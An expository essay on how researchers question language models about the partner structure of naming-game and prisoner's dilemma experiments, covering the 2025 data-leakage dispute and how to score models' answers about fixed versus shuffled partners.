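# Asking language models about the multi-agent structure of their tasks

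## Why the number of partners matters in a game

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces text in response to text. Researchers increasingly use these models as players in the games that economists and sociologists use to study people. Most of these games need at least two players. The *multi-agent structure* of a game is who else takes part, how many others there are, and how the experimenter matches them with the model. The model isn't always told these facts. For example, its instructions may mention one other player, while the experimenter draws that player afresh from a group of two dozen each time. Several teams have asked models how they understand such situations. To judge the answers, readers first need to know how the structure affects a player.

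### A language model as a player

In each round of a typical experiment, a script sends the model a *prompt* containing the rules, the points for each outcome and a record of earlier rounds, called the *history*. The model returns a move. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) asked its models for an action and an explanation of it. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) asked for a single letter and resent the prompt whenever the model returned anything else. In these experiments the model keeps no memory of its own between rounds, so its only information about the past is the history, which often covers only the last few rounds.

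With a *fixed partner*, the model plays with the same other player in every round. With *shuffled partners*, the experimenter draws a partner for each round or match from a group called the *population*. The model still meets one other player at a time, so a single round looks the same under either arrangement.

### The naming game

The *naming game* isolates the problem of agreeing on something arbitrary, such as the word "spam" for junk email. Players meet in pairs, each chooses a name without seeing the other's choice, and both receive a reward if the names match.

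Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, found that the number of possible partners determined whether a group settled on a common name. They recruited people online to play a naming game. In each round, two participants saw the same photograph of a face and had twenty seconds to type a name for it. Each earned 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if they didn't, then moved on to another partner. The experimenters varied how many partners a person could meet, which the participants couldn't see. In some groups of 24, each participant had only four possible partners. In others, anyone could meet anyone. The groups with few partners had quick local successes but then stalled, and after about 25 rounds no name had spread to more than 45% of a group. In the freely mixing groups, pairs failed more often at the start, but everyone was using the same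 name by round 22.

Ten years later, *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, *Science Advances*, May 2025) replaced the people with language models. The population has 24 agents, all copies of one model, each with its own history. At every step the program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from a list of ten single letters in random order. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. Each agent sees its last five games, with its own choice, its partner's choice and the points. The prompt describes one other player and doesn't mention the population. The four models tested were Meta's Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

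At the start, agents have an empty history and match only by luck, and several names are about equally popular. Then one name becomes dominant. In three of the four models, the whole population had settled on a single name by population round 15; Llama-2-70b-Chat, the least advanced of the four, took longer. An agent's points depend only on its current pair, so the scoring does not reward agreement across the group. In further tests with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, larger populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement at a comparable speed.

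A population round contains more pairings in a larger group. Centola and Baronchelli counted one round for every N/2 pairings in a group of N, so that each person plays once per round on average. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 paper, counts one round for every N pairings. In a group of 24, fifteen rounds are therefore 180 pairings on the first count and 360 on the second. Twenty-four agents form 276 possible pairs, so on either count two given agents have met only about once on average by the time everyone uses the same name, and the convention cannot depend on a long history between particular partners.

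The 2026 paper also shows that the size of the group can change which word wins. Flint and colleagues reduced the choice to two words and used newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. For every possible history, they recorded the probability that the model picks each word, then simulated populations of agents that follow those probabilities. With the pair "White" and "African", GPT-4o populations that reached agreement settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with a hundred and nearly all with a thousand. The prompt doesn't give the group's size, so an agent with a given history behaves the same way in a group of any size. Size affects the outcome through the histories that agents build up.

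### What a name earns

The points make it possible to say exactly what a player gains or loses by having the wrong picture of its partners. Take two of the letters, F and J, and let q be the share of possible partners who will play F next. An agent that plays F gains 100 points with probability q and loses 50 with probability 1 − q. On average it earns

100q − 50(1 − q) = 150q − 50.

The sum is zero when a third of the partners play F. With fewer than that, F loses points on average.

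Suppose an agent has just played F and matched. If it has a fixed partner who repeats a name after a match, q is 1, and playing F again earns 100 points. If the partners are shuffled, its next partner will probably be someone else. In a group of 24, the chance of getting the same partner again is 1 in 23, or a little over 4%. The better choice then depends on how common F is among the other players. If a quarter of them play F and the rest play J, F earns −12.5 points on average and J earns 62.5, so an agent that keeps playing F averages 75 points a round less than one that switches to J.

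| The next partner | F earns on average | J earns on average |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, and repeats F after a match | 100 | −50 |
| Shuffled; a quarter play F, the rest J | −12.5 | 62.5 |
| Shuffled; half play F, half J | 25 | 25 |

An agent cannot see q and has to estimate it from the history, and how it should read that history depends on whether its partner is fixed or shuffled. Suppose the other player chose J four times and then F, and the agent happened to try F in that last round and matched. With a fixed partner, the natural reading is that the partner has switched to F and will stay there, so the agent should repeat F. With shuffled partners, the five choices are closer to a small sample of the group. (In a group of 24, five randomly drawn partners are all different about 63% of the time.) If the agent estimates from this sample that four-fifths of the population favors J, the expected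 payoff is −20 points for F and 70 for J, so J is the better move even though the history is the same.

The structure also matters after a failure. Suppose each player plays the letter their partner played in the previous round. Two fixed partners who start with F and J will swap letters and fail every round for as long as both follow this rule. In a population, the same rule carries letters from one pair to the next, because each player takes their partner's letter to someone new.

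A strategy that works well for a pair can keep a population from agreeing. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), an answer to critics of the naming-game study, points out that an agent who locks in to the first successful name does well with a single partner. If all agents in a population did this, different pairs would lock in to different names and the group would never agree. If ten names stayed in equal use, each agent would match about one time in ten and, by the formula, lose about 35 points a round, which is no better than choosing at random.

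### Fixed and shuffled partners in the prisoner's dilemma

Experimental economists separated the two arrangements long before anyone tried them on language models, mostly because of another game, the *prisoner's dilemma*. Each of two players chooses to cooperate or to defect. *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments* (Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues, 2022) used a version in which both players get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always earns a player one point more, whatever the other player does, but both players get less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

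Economists write T for the reward of a lone defector, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for the lone cooperator. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. For repeated play they add the condition 2R > T + S, which ensures that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

The number of partners is irrelevant in a single round, where defection earns more, but it matters when the game is repeated. Suppose the partner plays tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the player's previous move. Over ten rounds with this fixed partner, steady cooperation earns 30 points, while steady defection earns 13 (4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine). A defector with shuffled partners avoids most of this retaliation, because the person who lost out is unlikely to be the next partner. The partner structure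 matters for predicting the next move in the naming game, but in the prisoner's dilemma it also determines whether a partner can reciprocate. An experiment that mixed fixed and shuffled partners would therefore average over two different problems.

People cooperate much more when they keep the same partner. Montero-Porras and colleagues had 92 people in Brussels play about 100 rounds with a fixed partner and 96 others play with a new partner each round. Gao and Raffo, who use this experiment as their human benchmark, give the cooperation rates as 56.1% with fixed partners and 28.5% with shuffled ones. Afterwards, 80% of players with a fixed partner said the other player's last move had influenced them, compared with 52% of those with shuffled partners.

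The prospect of meeting again seems to explain much of this. Zheng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with people that varied the chance of another round. Participants cooperated 9% of the time when there was no chance of another round, 27% when the chance was 50%, and 38% when it was 75%.

### What players know about their partners

The Brussels participants received instructions that matched the arrangement they played under. In the 2015 naming game, however, Centola and Baronchelli told players nothing about the size of the group, how many partners they would have or who their partner was in a given round. According to the 2025 reply by Flint Ashery and colleagues, several participants reported having guessed at some point in the game that they no longer had the same partner. The reply doesn't give the number of participants who guessed this or the clue that led them to it, so it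 is evidence only that people can notice such a change during play.

After the game, Centola and Baronchelli also surveyed participants, asking for the most popular name, the number of people in the game and the number of people they had dealt with. The answers to the last two questions did not differ significantly between conditions, although some participants had four possible partners and others had more than twenty. In the freely mixing groups, every respondent could give the winning name, but none knew how many people were using it. These players coordinated perfectly with strangers without knowing the size of their group, so success at the naming game is weak evidence that a player has understood the structure. There is no reason to expect it to be better evidence when the player is a language model.

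Individual moves are not much more informative. Once a population has agreed on F, each agent's history contains five matches on F. A fixed pair that agreed early has the same history, and in both cases the best move is F. Even when the history contains only a single match on F, repeating F is sensible under either arrangement, since the agent has no evidence for any other name. The best move differs between the two arrangements only for certain mixed histories, such as the one with four Js and an F. Even then, a model that chooses J may be treating its partners as a changing group, favoring the most frequent letter in the list, or simply showing a preference for J.

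A tester who sees only the letters therefore often cannot tell whether a model is treating the other player as one continuing partner or as the latest of many. This is the practical reason to ask the model, as Centola and Baronchelli asked their human players.

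## The 2025 experiments that asked models what game they were in

In May 2025, Flint Ashery and colleagues published their finding that groups of language models come to agree on a name. Later that month, two social scientists objected that the models might only be repeating what they had read about such games. To support this, they asked a range of models what the game reminded them of. The original team replied in June and asked the models a *structural question*, meaning one about the multi-agent structure of the game. They asked whether the models were playing one player or a whole population.

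### The data-leakage objection

*Data leakage* occurs when a model's training data contains the test it is later given, or the findings that the test is meant to produce. A model that has read the answers to an exam can score well without being able to solve the problems. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argued that this problem becomes more serious when researchers use language models to simulate a society. The training text includes scientific papers on how people behave in well-known games. Agents that recognize a naming game may know that its players end up with a common name, and may simply act out that result.

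Two explanations are "observationally equivalent" when they predict the same observations. Agents that work out a convention from their own encounters could produce the same sequence of letters as agents that imitate players they have read about. Running the simulation more times would not help decide between these explanations.

Flint Ashery and colleagues had considered this risk in their study's supplement, arguing that no letter could be the known right answer because every letter has the same payoff. They also replaced the letters with random six-character strings and rewrote the prompt, once as a narrative and once as bullet points. The groups still reached agreement. Barrie and Törnberg thought these precautions were insufficient because new labels and wording don't change the rules, so a model can still recognize the kind of game.

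Barrie and Törnberg also objected to the simulation code. In the standard mathematical model of the naming game, each agent keeps a list of words, and after a match both agents delete every word except the one that matched. They wrote that the code contained this rule, which would make it trivial that agents repeat a successful name. However, the supplement describes the deletion rule only for the mathematical model, which the team simulated as a baseline. The language models saw the full list of names in every round, and they could abandon a successful name. When the team started groups of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct agents with histories containing only matches on the letter Q, the groups moved to M on their own, which would have been impossible if the program had deleted M from their lists. In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues defended the rule as a standard part of the naming game and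 did not make this point. The data leakage objection is more serious, and both sides tested it by asking models questions.

### Three questions about the rules

Barrie and Törnberg gave each model the rules from the original prompt, which describe a game of 100 rounds between two players. They left out the history, so the models saw a game in which nobody had yet moved. They introduced the rules as "a description of something" and asked three things:

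1. whether the setup resembled any model or theory in social science, and how;
2. what the best move is after a success, if the model knew it;
3. "how you think the game will converge globally".

They asked 14 models this ten times each, for a total of 140 answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 classified the answers, and the two researchers checked its classifications by hand.

Barrie and Törnberg's chart gives the percentage of runs in which each model got each point right. Most of the models recognized a coordination game, recommended repeating the successful action and predicted convergence, though they did worst on the prediction. Barrie and Törnberg add that these successes include the models from the original study, but of the four models that had played the naming game, their list contains only Llama 3 70B and a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B are missing.

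Barrie and Törnberg print one answer in full, from GPT-4.1. The model classified the setup as a pure coordination game, in which the players benefit from making the same choice, and connected the repeated version with how social conventions form. It recommended repeating an action after a success, because any change risks turning a 100-point gain into a 50-point loss. On the third question, it predicted some early mismatches, after which "rational players will 'lock in' to the first successful coordination point" and stay there. Barrie and Törnberg acknowledge that it did not mention the naming game by name.

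The three answers differ in how much they show about training data. A model can name the coordination game only if it has encountered the term. The advice to repeat a successful action, which is the correct answer to the second question, is weak evidence of leakage because someone who has never heard of game theory could work it out from the payoffs. The third answer would be the most informative if it showed that models predict agreement across whole groups, because that is the finding they allegedly copied.

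### A single player or a whole population

Flint Ashery and colleagues doubted that the third question had tested this. For their reply, they kept the critics' prompt but replaced the final question with one asking whether the model thought it was playing against "a single player or a whole population". They ran the new prompt five times on each of eight models.

| Developer | Models that Barrie and Törnberg asked | Models that Flint Ashery and colleagues asked |
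|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024 version) |
| Meta | Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 Instruct, Llama 3 70B Instruct | Llama 3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct |
| Others | DeepSeek-R1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 3 4B | None |

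All 40 answers described a game between two players, a sensible reading of a prompt that mentions only Player 1 and Player 2. Llama 3.1 wrote that there was "no indication of a population or multiple opponents". Claude 3 Opus answered that it was facing one opponent repeatedly, and that a description of a population game would probably have mentioned "a different or random opponent each round". GPT-4.1 wrote that the description "is framed as a two-player game".

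According to Flint Ashery and colleagues, the most capable models also responded that a population would change both the best strategy and how the game converges. GPT-4.1's example was a population in which the payoff might depend on how common each choice is, as in evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through groups. The researchers note that agents in their naming game never receive information about how common each choice is. GPT-4.1's example therefore described a different population game from the one they had run.

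### Two meanings of "globally"

Researchers who study conventions use "global" for what holds across a whole population and "local" for agreement within a pair. Barrie and Törnberg evidently had this meaning in mind, because their argument is about how local choices lead to a norm that everyone shares. But their prompt described two players and no population. A model that took the description literally would understand "converge globally" as a question about where the two players end up in the long run.

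The printed answer from GPT-4.1 fits this second meaning. Under the heading of global convergence, it described how "both" players search for a common choice and then have reason to keep it. Flint Ashery and colleagues reviewed the answers that the critics had stored online and found that most also used "both" or otherwise implied a two-player game. The scoring did not separate the two meanings either, because the criterion was whether an answer predicted convergence to "a unique global equilibrium", which an answer about a single pair could satisfy.

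The third result therefore does not support the critics' argument. A model can correctly predict that two players who have matched will keep matching, yet be unable to predict what 24 players will do when a program keeps reshuffling them.

Neither team asked the models to predict what would happen in a population. They could have described the 24 agents and the random pairing, then asked whether all the agents would end up using the same name. The remarks about how a population would change the game suggest that the stronger models had some relevant knowledge.

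Most papers on the naming game concern large populations, so Flint Ashery and colleagues also argue that a model relying on those papers would have thought of a population. In their view, the models' failure to do so in the 40 answers "strongly suggests" that the models were not using prior information. This conclusion is too strong, because the prompt gives a model every reason to answer "one player", whatever it has read. Two-player coordination games are also standard textbook material, and GPT-4.1 was plainly using such material when it compared the setup to the "Battle of the Sexes", a classic game for two. The models could have learned from books how to play the game even though they did not describe it as a population game.

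### Whether the recommended strategy would produce agreement

If the models had learned a strategy from their training data, we should be able to check whether that strategy leads a group to a common name. GPT-4.1 had described locking in to the first success. Flint Ashery and colleagues pointed out that this would leave a group divided. Their groups did agree, so the agents cannot have been following that strategy rigidly.

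This argument works against a permanent lock-in, but GPT-4.1's answer to the second question was only to repeat a successful action "in the next round". What happens to the group then depends on what agents do after a failure, which nobody asked the models about.

Suppose that agents repeat a name after a match and adopt their partner's name after a mismatch. In the original study, Llama 3.1 agents choosing between two names did nearly this in their second game. This rule does not lead to agreement. In a group of 24, for example, 14 agents might play F and 10 might play J. When an F player meets a J player, they swap names, and when two players match, both keep theirs. The totals therefore stay at 14 and 10 as long as everyone follows the rule, and occasional lapses only make them drift at random.

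Agents that use more of their history can do better. Suppose that each agent plays whichever of the two letters its partners chose most often in its last five games, and that 60% of the group currently plays F. The chance that at least three of five randomly drawn partners played F is

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.68.

Once the agents have replaced all five games in their histories, about 68% of them will play F. The same calculation gives 81% after five more games and 95% after another five. These figures are approximate because the calculation treats the share of F players as constant while the histories fill up. The small majority grows until nearly all the agents play F, although none of them knows that a population exists.

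So the data-leakage explanation doesn't have to claim that an agent knows any research finding about groups, or even recognizes the game. A general habit of doing what others have recently done is enough, and a model may well have learned that habit from its training data. But the habit is much less specific than a memory of how naming games end, and people who play the game presumably have a similar one. Barrie and Törnberg accept a version of this comparison. They cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the outcomes that theory predicts, and call this a human form of data leakage.

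### Committed minorities and scripted outcomes

Flint Ashery and colleagues also used an experiment from their original study in which they tried to overturn an existing convention. They gave the agents a choice of two names, Q and M, and filled every agent's history with successful matches on one of them. Then they added *committed* agents, which always play the other name. If enough of the group is committed, the remaining agents switch to that name too.

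| Model | Size of group | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b-Chat | 24 | 16 | 11 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |

According to the reply, the models would ignore the committed agents and keep their existing name if they were following a script that ended on that name, or if they were playing the supposedly optimal strategy of staying with a convention once it exists. The zero in the table is the spontaneous move from Q to M by Llama 3.1. This move contradicts GPT-4.1's advice especially clearly because the agents left Q even though they had experienced only success with it.

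The experiment rules out a fixed script, since the moves depended on what the other agents played. It is weaker evidence against the models applying a learned strategy, because a simple strategy can produce the same reversals. In a group of 24 with five committed agents, an ordinary agent meets a committed one in 5 of 23 games on average, so at the outset the established name is worth about 67 points a round and the alternative −17. But an agent that sees only its last five games has a 7% chance of having met committed partners in at least three of them, and if it plays the majority choice, it will then switch. Its later partners therefore see the new name more often. If the calculation is repeated each time the five-game histories are replaced, the share of ordinary agents using the new name rises from 7% to 13%, 19% and 26%, and eventually the whole group switches. The Claude groups also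 needed five committed agents to switch. That match may be a coincidence, but the calculation shows that copying the recent majority is enough to produce this kind of reversal.

Training can directly affect which name a group settles on, which is a separate matter from whether the group agrees at all. When all 26 letters were available, Llama-3-70B-Instruct agents overwhelmingly chose A before they had any history, and their groups settled on A. Copies of one model can evidently agree because they share a preference, with little help from interaction. In the main experiments, which used ten letters without A, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no significant initial preference, but their groups still agreed.

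Even when agents had no initial preference, some names won more often than others. When the only choices were Q and M, M won all 40 runs with both Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, 36 of 40 with Llama 2, and 26 of 40 with Claude. Flint Ashery and colleagues consider this *collective bias* hard to explain by data leakage. They are right that the models could not have learned to prefer M from published findings about naming games. But the bias must still come partly from the models, since the payoffs are the same for both letters and the results differ between models. Agents that start with no preference develop one through interaction, as their histories fill up.

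### What neither side could test

Both teams agree that the models could recognize a coordination game when asked, but the models may not have used that knowledge while playing. In Barrie and Törnberg's experiment, a model had several paragraphs to discuss social theory when questioned. During the naming game, it had to give its choice of letter first, and the program cut off its output after six tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so it could not write out an analysis before choosing.

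Flint Ashery and colleagues made a similar argument in their reply. They wrote that a model that recognizes a game might still take the prompt literally, because the prompt could override what the model has learned. They conceded that this is "difficult to test conclusively". Neither side has shown whether prior knowledge guided the models' moves or the prompt overrode it.

The original authors don't reject the general worry either. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. A large literature reports that people often turn down small offers. In informal trials in early 2024, the authors found that most models, when asked, attributed their choices in this game to that literature. They concluded that leakage may make the game unsuitable for testing language models. So they took models' statements about their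 own choices fairly seriously in the ultimatum game, but gave less weight to what models recognized in the naming game. The games do differ in a relevant way, since the ultimatum game has a well-known human result to copy and the naming game has no known winning letter. But a model's answer to a question is no more reliable as evidence in one game than in the other.

Barrie and Törnberg suggested three approaches. Researchers could invent a game that appears nowhere in the training data, although it would also have to correspond to some human behavior worth studying. They could look inside the model with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into recognizable components. Or they could measure how well the model predicts the text of the prompt, since unusually good predictions can indicate that it has seen similar text before. Barrie and Törnberg left open whether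 any of these would work for simulated societies.

The difficulty has since come up in other games. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) discusses a simulation based on the El Farol Bar problem, in which people must decide whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded. The experimenters saw the same behavior when they shortened "El Farol Bar" to "Bar", but Anagnou and Salge, citing Barrie and Törnberg, point out that the models could still have recognized the structure of the problem. In the naming game, they are more concerned with the scoring, because the experimenter rewards matching and earlier work had already established that such rewards produce conventions. They think the study shows that language models can sustain a convention when given a reason to, and that it was not designed to show where models' norms come from.

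Two later naming-game studies build on this work, but neither provides newer answers about the population. Flint and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, Microsoft's Phi-4, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 understood the prompt, using 100 randomly generated histories for each model. They asked about the rules, the order of past moves and the score, but not about the number of partners. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reuses the choice probabilities that Flint and colleagues extracted from those four models instead of querying a model at every step. The 40 answers about a single player come from models released between March 2024 and April 2025. Those models were several generations old by the end of 2026, so their answers are weak evidence of how a current model would respond.

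## Deciding what the correct answer is

In all 40 answers that Flint Ashery and colleagues reported in their reply, the models described a single opponent. The simulation behind the dispute had 24 players. Whether the models were right depends on whether a tester compares their answers with the *stated structure*, which the prompt describes, the *implied structure*, which the history gives evidence for, or the *actual structure*, which the experimenter's program runs. These often agree, but they differ in the naming game, so the same answer can be right by one standard and wrong by another.

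### The wording of the naming-game prompt

The prompt in the original study opens with Player 1 playing a partnership game "with Player 2 for 100 rounds". It then gives the rules for points and each player's objective, which is to maximize "their own accumulated point tally" given the behavior of "the other player", in the singular. The history that follows labels every past partner "Player 2", although the last five were often five different agents. The prompt ends with the current round, Player 1's score and a request for the letter that Player 1 should pick.

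Flint Ashery and colleagues write that this prompt "does not specify that agents are part of a population" and gives no detail of how the program selects a partner. In the reply they add that it "explicitly introduces a two-player interaction". Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. Every round of the simulation is an interaction between two players, but the prompt describes 100 rounds, and over that many rounds the simulation is not a two-player game.

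The prompt is merely incomplete only if "Player 2" means a role that different agents fill, as "White" in chess means whoever has the white pieces. The objective makes this reading difficult, because Player 2 is supposed to maximize an accumulated tally, and a role filled by a different agent every round has no tally of its own. The bullet-point version of the prompt is more explicit and describes "a repeated 2-player game". The stricter reading, in which Player 2 is a single agent, seems better, and it is how the models took the prompt. On that reading, the prompt describes a different game from the one the program runs, with a fixed partner instead of shuffled ones.

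"One player" is therefore the correct answer given the structure stated in the prompt, even though the simulation involves a whole population. A model would answer "a whole population" only if it misread the prompt or recognized the experiment.

However, the models that answered the question were not in the simulation. Barrie and Törnberg had introduced the rules as a description, and the reply kept their format. No game was running, so the "you" in the question had no opponent, and there was no history from which a model could have detected a change of partner. Because there was no actual structure for the answers to match, a tester can mark those 40 answers only against the stated structure, and by that standard all of them are correct.

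### What makes a partner a different player

When every player is a copy of one model, two agents are different players only because the program stores a separate history for each and inserts the right one into the prompt. With a fixed partner, the program uses and updates the same two histories every round. With shuffled partners, it draws a different stored history for the other side. The model never sees its partner's history when choosing a letter, so it can learn about the actual structure only from the moves that history leads to.

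The same prompt can be accurate in one run and misleading in another. Flint and colleagues simulated groups ranging from two agents to about 10,000. An agent's first prompt is the same at both sizes, but an agent in a group of two has a fixed partner, while one in a group of 10,000 will almost never meet the same partner twice in a row.

In Gao and Raffo's prisoner's dilemma experiments, the mismatch is reversed. Their prompt for the fixed-partner condition specifies "the SAME other player". In the shuffled condition, they told the model that its opponent would change across rounds, but the script paired it with an agent that received no record of earlier rounds. This agent is a reasonable stand-in for a series of strangers, because it cannot return a favor or punish a defection. But a model that reported facing a new opponent each round would only be repeating its instructions. It could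 not have checked them against the other player's moves, because an agent without memory behaves the same way whether the experimenter counts it as one player or many.

### What a correct answer shows in each condition

A tester who wants to know how a model arrives at its answer can vary the prompt and the history separately. The prompt can describe a fixed partner, a population, or neither. A history is *telling* if its moves are much more likely under one arrangement than under the other. For example, a partner who always plays the letter that the model played in the previous round is probably fixed, because a stranger would not know that letter. Shuffled partners evenly split between two letters would produce this pattern by chance in one of 16 five-round histories.

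| The prompt | No history | Uninformative history | Telling history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes one fixed partner | Reading | Reading | Reading; the history agrees, so the answer is no evidence of inference |
| Describes a population | Reading | Reading | Reading; the history agrees, so the answer is no evidence of inference |
| Leaves the matter open | Default assumption; the correct answer is "cannot tell" | Default assumption; the correct answer is "cannot tell" | Inference |
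| Contradicts the history | Cannot occur | Cannot occur | Reading if the answer follows the prompt, inference if it follows the history |

The entries are valid only if the tester also runs a comparison. A model that assumes a single opponent whatever it reads will answer correctly on every prompt that describes one. The tester can tell that the model has read the prompt only if its answer changes when the prompt describes a population instead. The 2025 reply used only one description, so the 40 answers don't fully establish whether the models read it or relied on a default assumption, although several models cited the wording to support their answers. Tests of inference likewise need informative histories from both fixed partners and populations, because a model that always answers "one player" will be right about every history from a fixed partner.

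Scoring takes some care when the prompt leaves open whether the other player is the same in every round. A prompt might read "In each round, you and another player each choose a letter", with a history that lists "the other player's choice" and no names. If a model answers "one player" without further evidence, it is giving its default assumption. That assumption has some basis because, as Claude 3 Opus pointed out in the 2025 reply, a prompt about a population would probably have included that detail. But a tester shouldn't mark the answer as correct just because the program is running a fixed pair.

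The 2015 naming game came close to this condition with human players, who did not know that they were part of a larger population, according to City, University of London's *Explaining spontaneous social conventions*. Some players may have suspected it, however. Centola and Baronchelli write that recruits returned at a set time to play with "a group of anonymous, randomly selected subjects", and anyone who read those words in the invitation had a strong hint that there was a larger group. Even so, the players' similar survey answers about group size and partners were probably guesses from a common starting point.

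The labels in a history can also show the structure. *Generalizing meanings from partners to populations* (Hawkins, Goodman and colleagues, 2020) studied how people carry the meaning of a word from one partner to the next. Participants in groups of four each played a block of rounds with every other member in turn. They could identify their partners, so they knew when a new one arrived and only had to work out how much that partner would resemble the old ones. In a simulation of the paper's theory, a listener who had adapted to one partner went back almost to its starting expectations when the second arrived. Its initial accuracy was 50% with the first partner and about 75% with the fourth. A player can only learn in this way if it can tell when its partner changes. If the naming-game history listed "Player 7" and then "Player 15", the model could read the change from the labels. With "Player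 2" in every entry, it has to infer the change even though the label suggests that the partner is the same.

In the early rounds of the naming game, the agents were often in the bottom row of the table, where the prompt described one partner but the history came from several. The questioning experiments tested the top-left cell, so their results cannot show what an agent in the middle of a game would have answered.

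### How much one change of letter reveals

Suppose a model and its partner have just matched on F, and the partner plays J in the next round. How strongly does this suggest that the partner is someone new?

The answer depends on how often a fixed partner would switch names after a match. In the original study, Llama 3.1 agents choosing between two names repeated a successful name 99.4% of the time, so a fixed partner who behaves like them switches with probability 0.006. If partners are shuffled and the group is evenly split between F and J, the next partner after a match on F plays J with probability 0.5. A switch is therefore 0.5 / 0.006 ≈ 83 times as likely with shuffled partners.

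Bayes' rule combines this ratio with what the model believed beforehand:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose the model trusts the prompt and starts out nearly certain that its partner is fixed, giving shuffled partners a probability of only 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. After one switch, the odds are 83 to 99, a probability of about 46%. After a second switch following another match, the odds are about 70 to 1, or 99%, so the model should now be nearly certain that partners are shuffled.

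Each time the partner repeats a letter after a match, that is evidence for a fixed partner, though it is much weaker than the evidence a switch gives for shuffled partners. A fixed partner repeats with probability 0.994 and a shuffled one with probability 0.5, so each repeat roughly halves the odds of shuffled partners. With one switch and one repeat in the history, the probability of shuffled partners is about 30%, compared with 46% without the repeat.

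The result depends heavily on how often a fixed partner switches letters after a match. If fixed partners switch after 10% of matches, perhaps to experiment, the ratio falls from 83 to 5. One switch then raises the probability of shuffled partners from 1% to about 5%, and two raise it to 20%. If the model repeats its letter after every match, a five-round history can contain at most two such switches, because each one causes a mismatch and the players must match again before the next. On these assumptions, a model could see two switches and still be right to answer "one player".

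The starting probability matters too. If a model gives shuffled partners a starting probability of 1 in 10,000 because the prompt names Player 2 so plainly, two switches raise it to only 41%, even with the ratio of 83. A model that sides with the prompt when the history contradicts it may therefore have noticed the evidence and weighed it reasonably. To mark the model's answer by the implied structure, the tester has to decide how reliable a fixed partner is and how far the model should trust the prompt. It would be fairer to put both in the prompt, for example by writing that a player who has just matched almost always repeats the letter, and that partners are as likely to be shuffled as fixed. With even starting odds, a single switch raises the probability of shuffled partners to about 99%.

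### Histories that cannot settle the question

The assumption of an evenly split group holds only early in a run. If 90% of the group already plays F, the chance that a new partner plays J is 0.1, the ratio drops to about 17, and one switch raises the probability from 1% to only 14%. Such switches also become rarer as agreement spreads. Once everyone plays F, both arrangements produce the same five matches. These matches are evidence against an evenly split group, but not against one that has already agreed. By the implied structure, the correct answer is now "cannot tell", although the stated and actual structures have not changed.

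This affects which part of a run a tester should take histories from. When Flint Ashery and colleagues started groups from complete agreement, the groups kept to their name with only minor fluctuations, apart from Llama 3.1's move from Q to M. Histories from late in a run will therefore be almost identical lists of matches, and a test that used them would mostly measure default assumptions or reading.

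Committed agents can keep the histories informative. When there are too few of them to overturn the convention, the group settles into a mixed state in which the minority name never disappears. Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups needed five committed agents to switch. With four in a group of 24, an ordinary agent would meet a committed one in 4 of every 23 games on average. If the other agents kept to the established name, about 62% of five-game histories would include at least one game with a committed agent, however long the run had lasted.

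### Prompts that give the matching rule in full

The difficulty largely disappears if the experimenter describes the matching. For their prisoner's dilemma experiment, Zheng and colleagues adapted the instructions from an earlier study with human participants. The players belong to a Red group or a Blue group, and each match pairs one player from each. In the version with the longest matches, the experimenters roll a four-sided die after every round, and when it lands on 4, the match ends and everyone gets a new partner. They tell the model that it will not be "paired twice with the same participant during the session", and that this part of the session will consist of four matches with four different participants. A message before each round confirms whether the partner is the same or new, and the history covers only the current match.

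With this prompt, a tester can ask detailed structural questions and know the answers. The model faces the same participant after a 3, never meets that participant again after a 4, and meets four participants in this part of the session. The program matches the prompt on all these points. It rotates 12 Red agents past 12 Blue ones so that each pair meets at most once.

According to the instructions, the model's decisions in one match cannot affect, even indirectly, the decisions of anyone it meets later, because it will not meet its partners' later partners either. In the naming game, a letter that an agent plays now can influence its later partners through other pairs. An agent that knew only that its partners changed would not know which of these situations it was in.

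This prompt states the matching in full, so a correct answer to questions about it shows that the model read the prompt, but not that it could have worked out the matching for itself.

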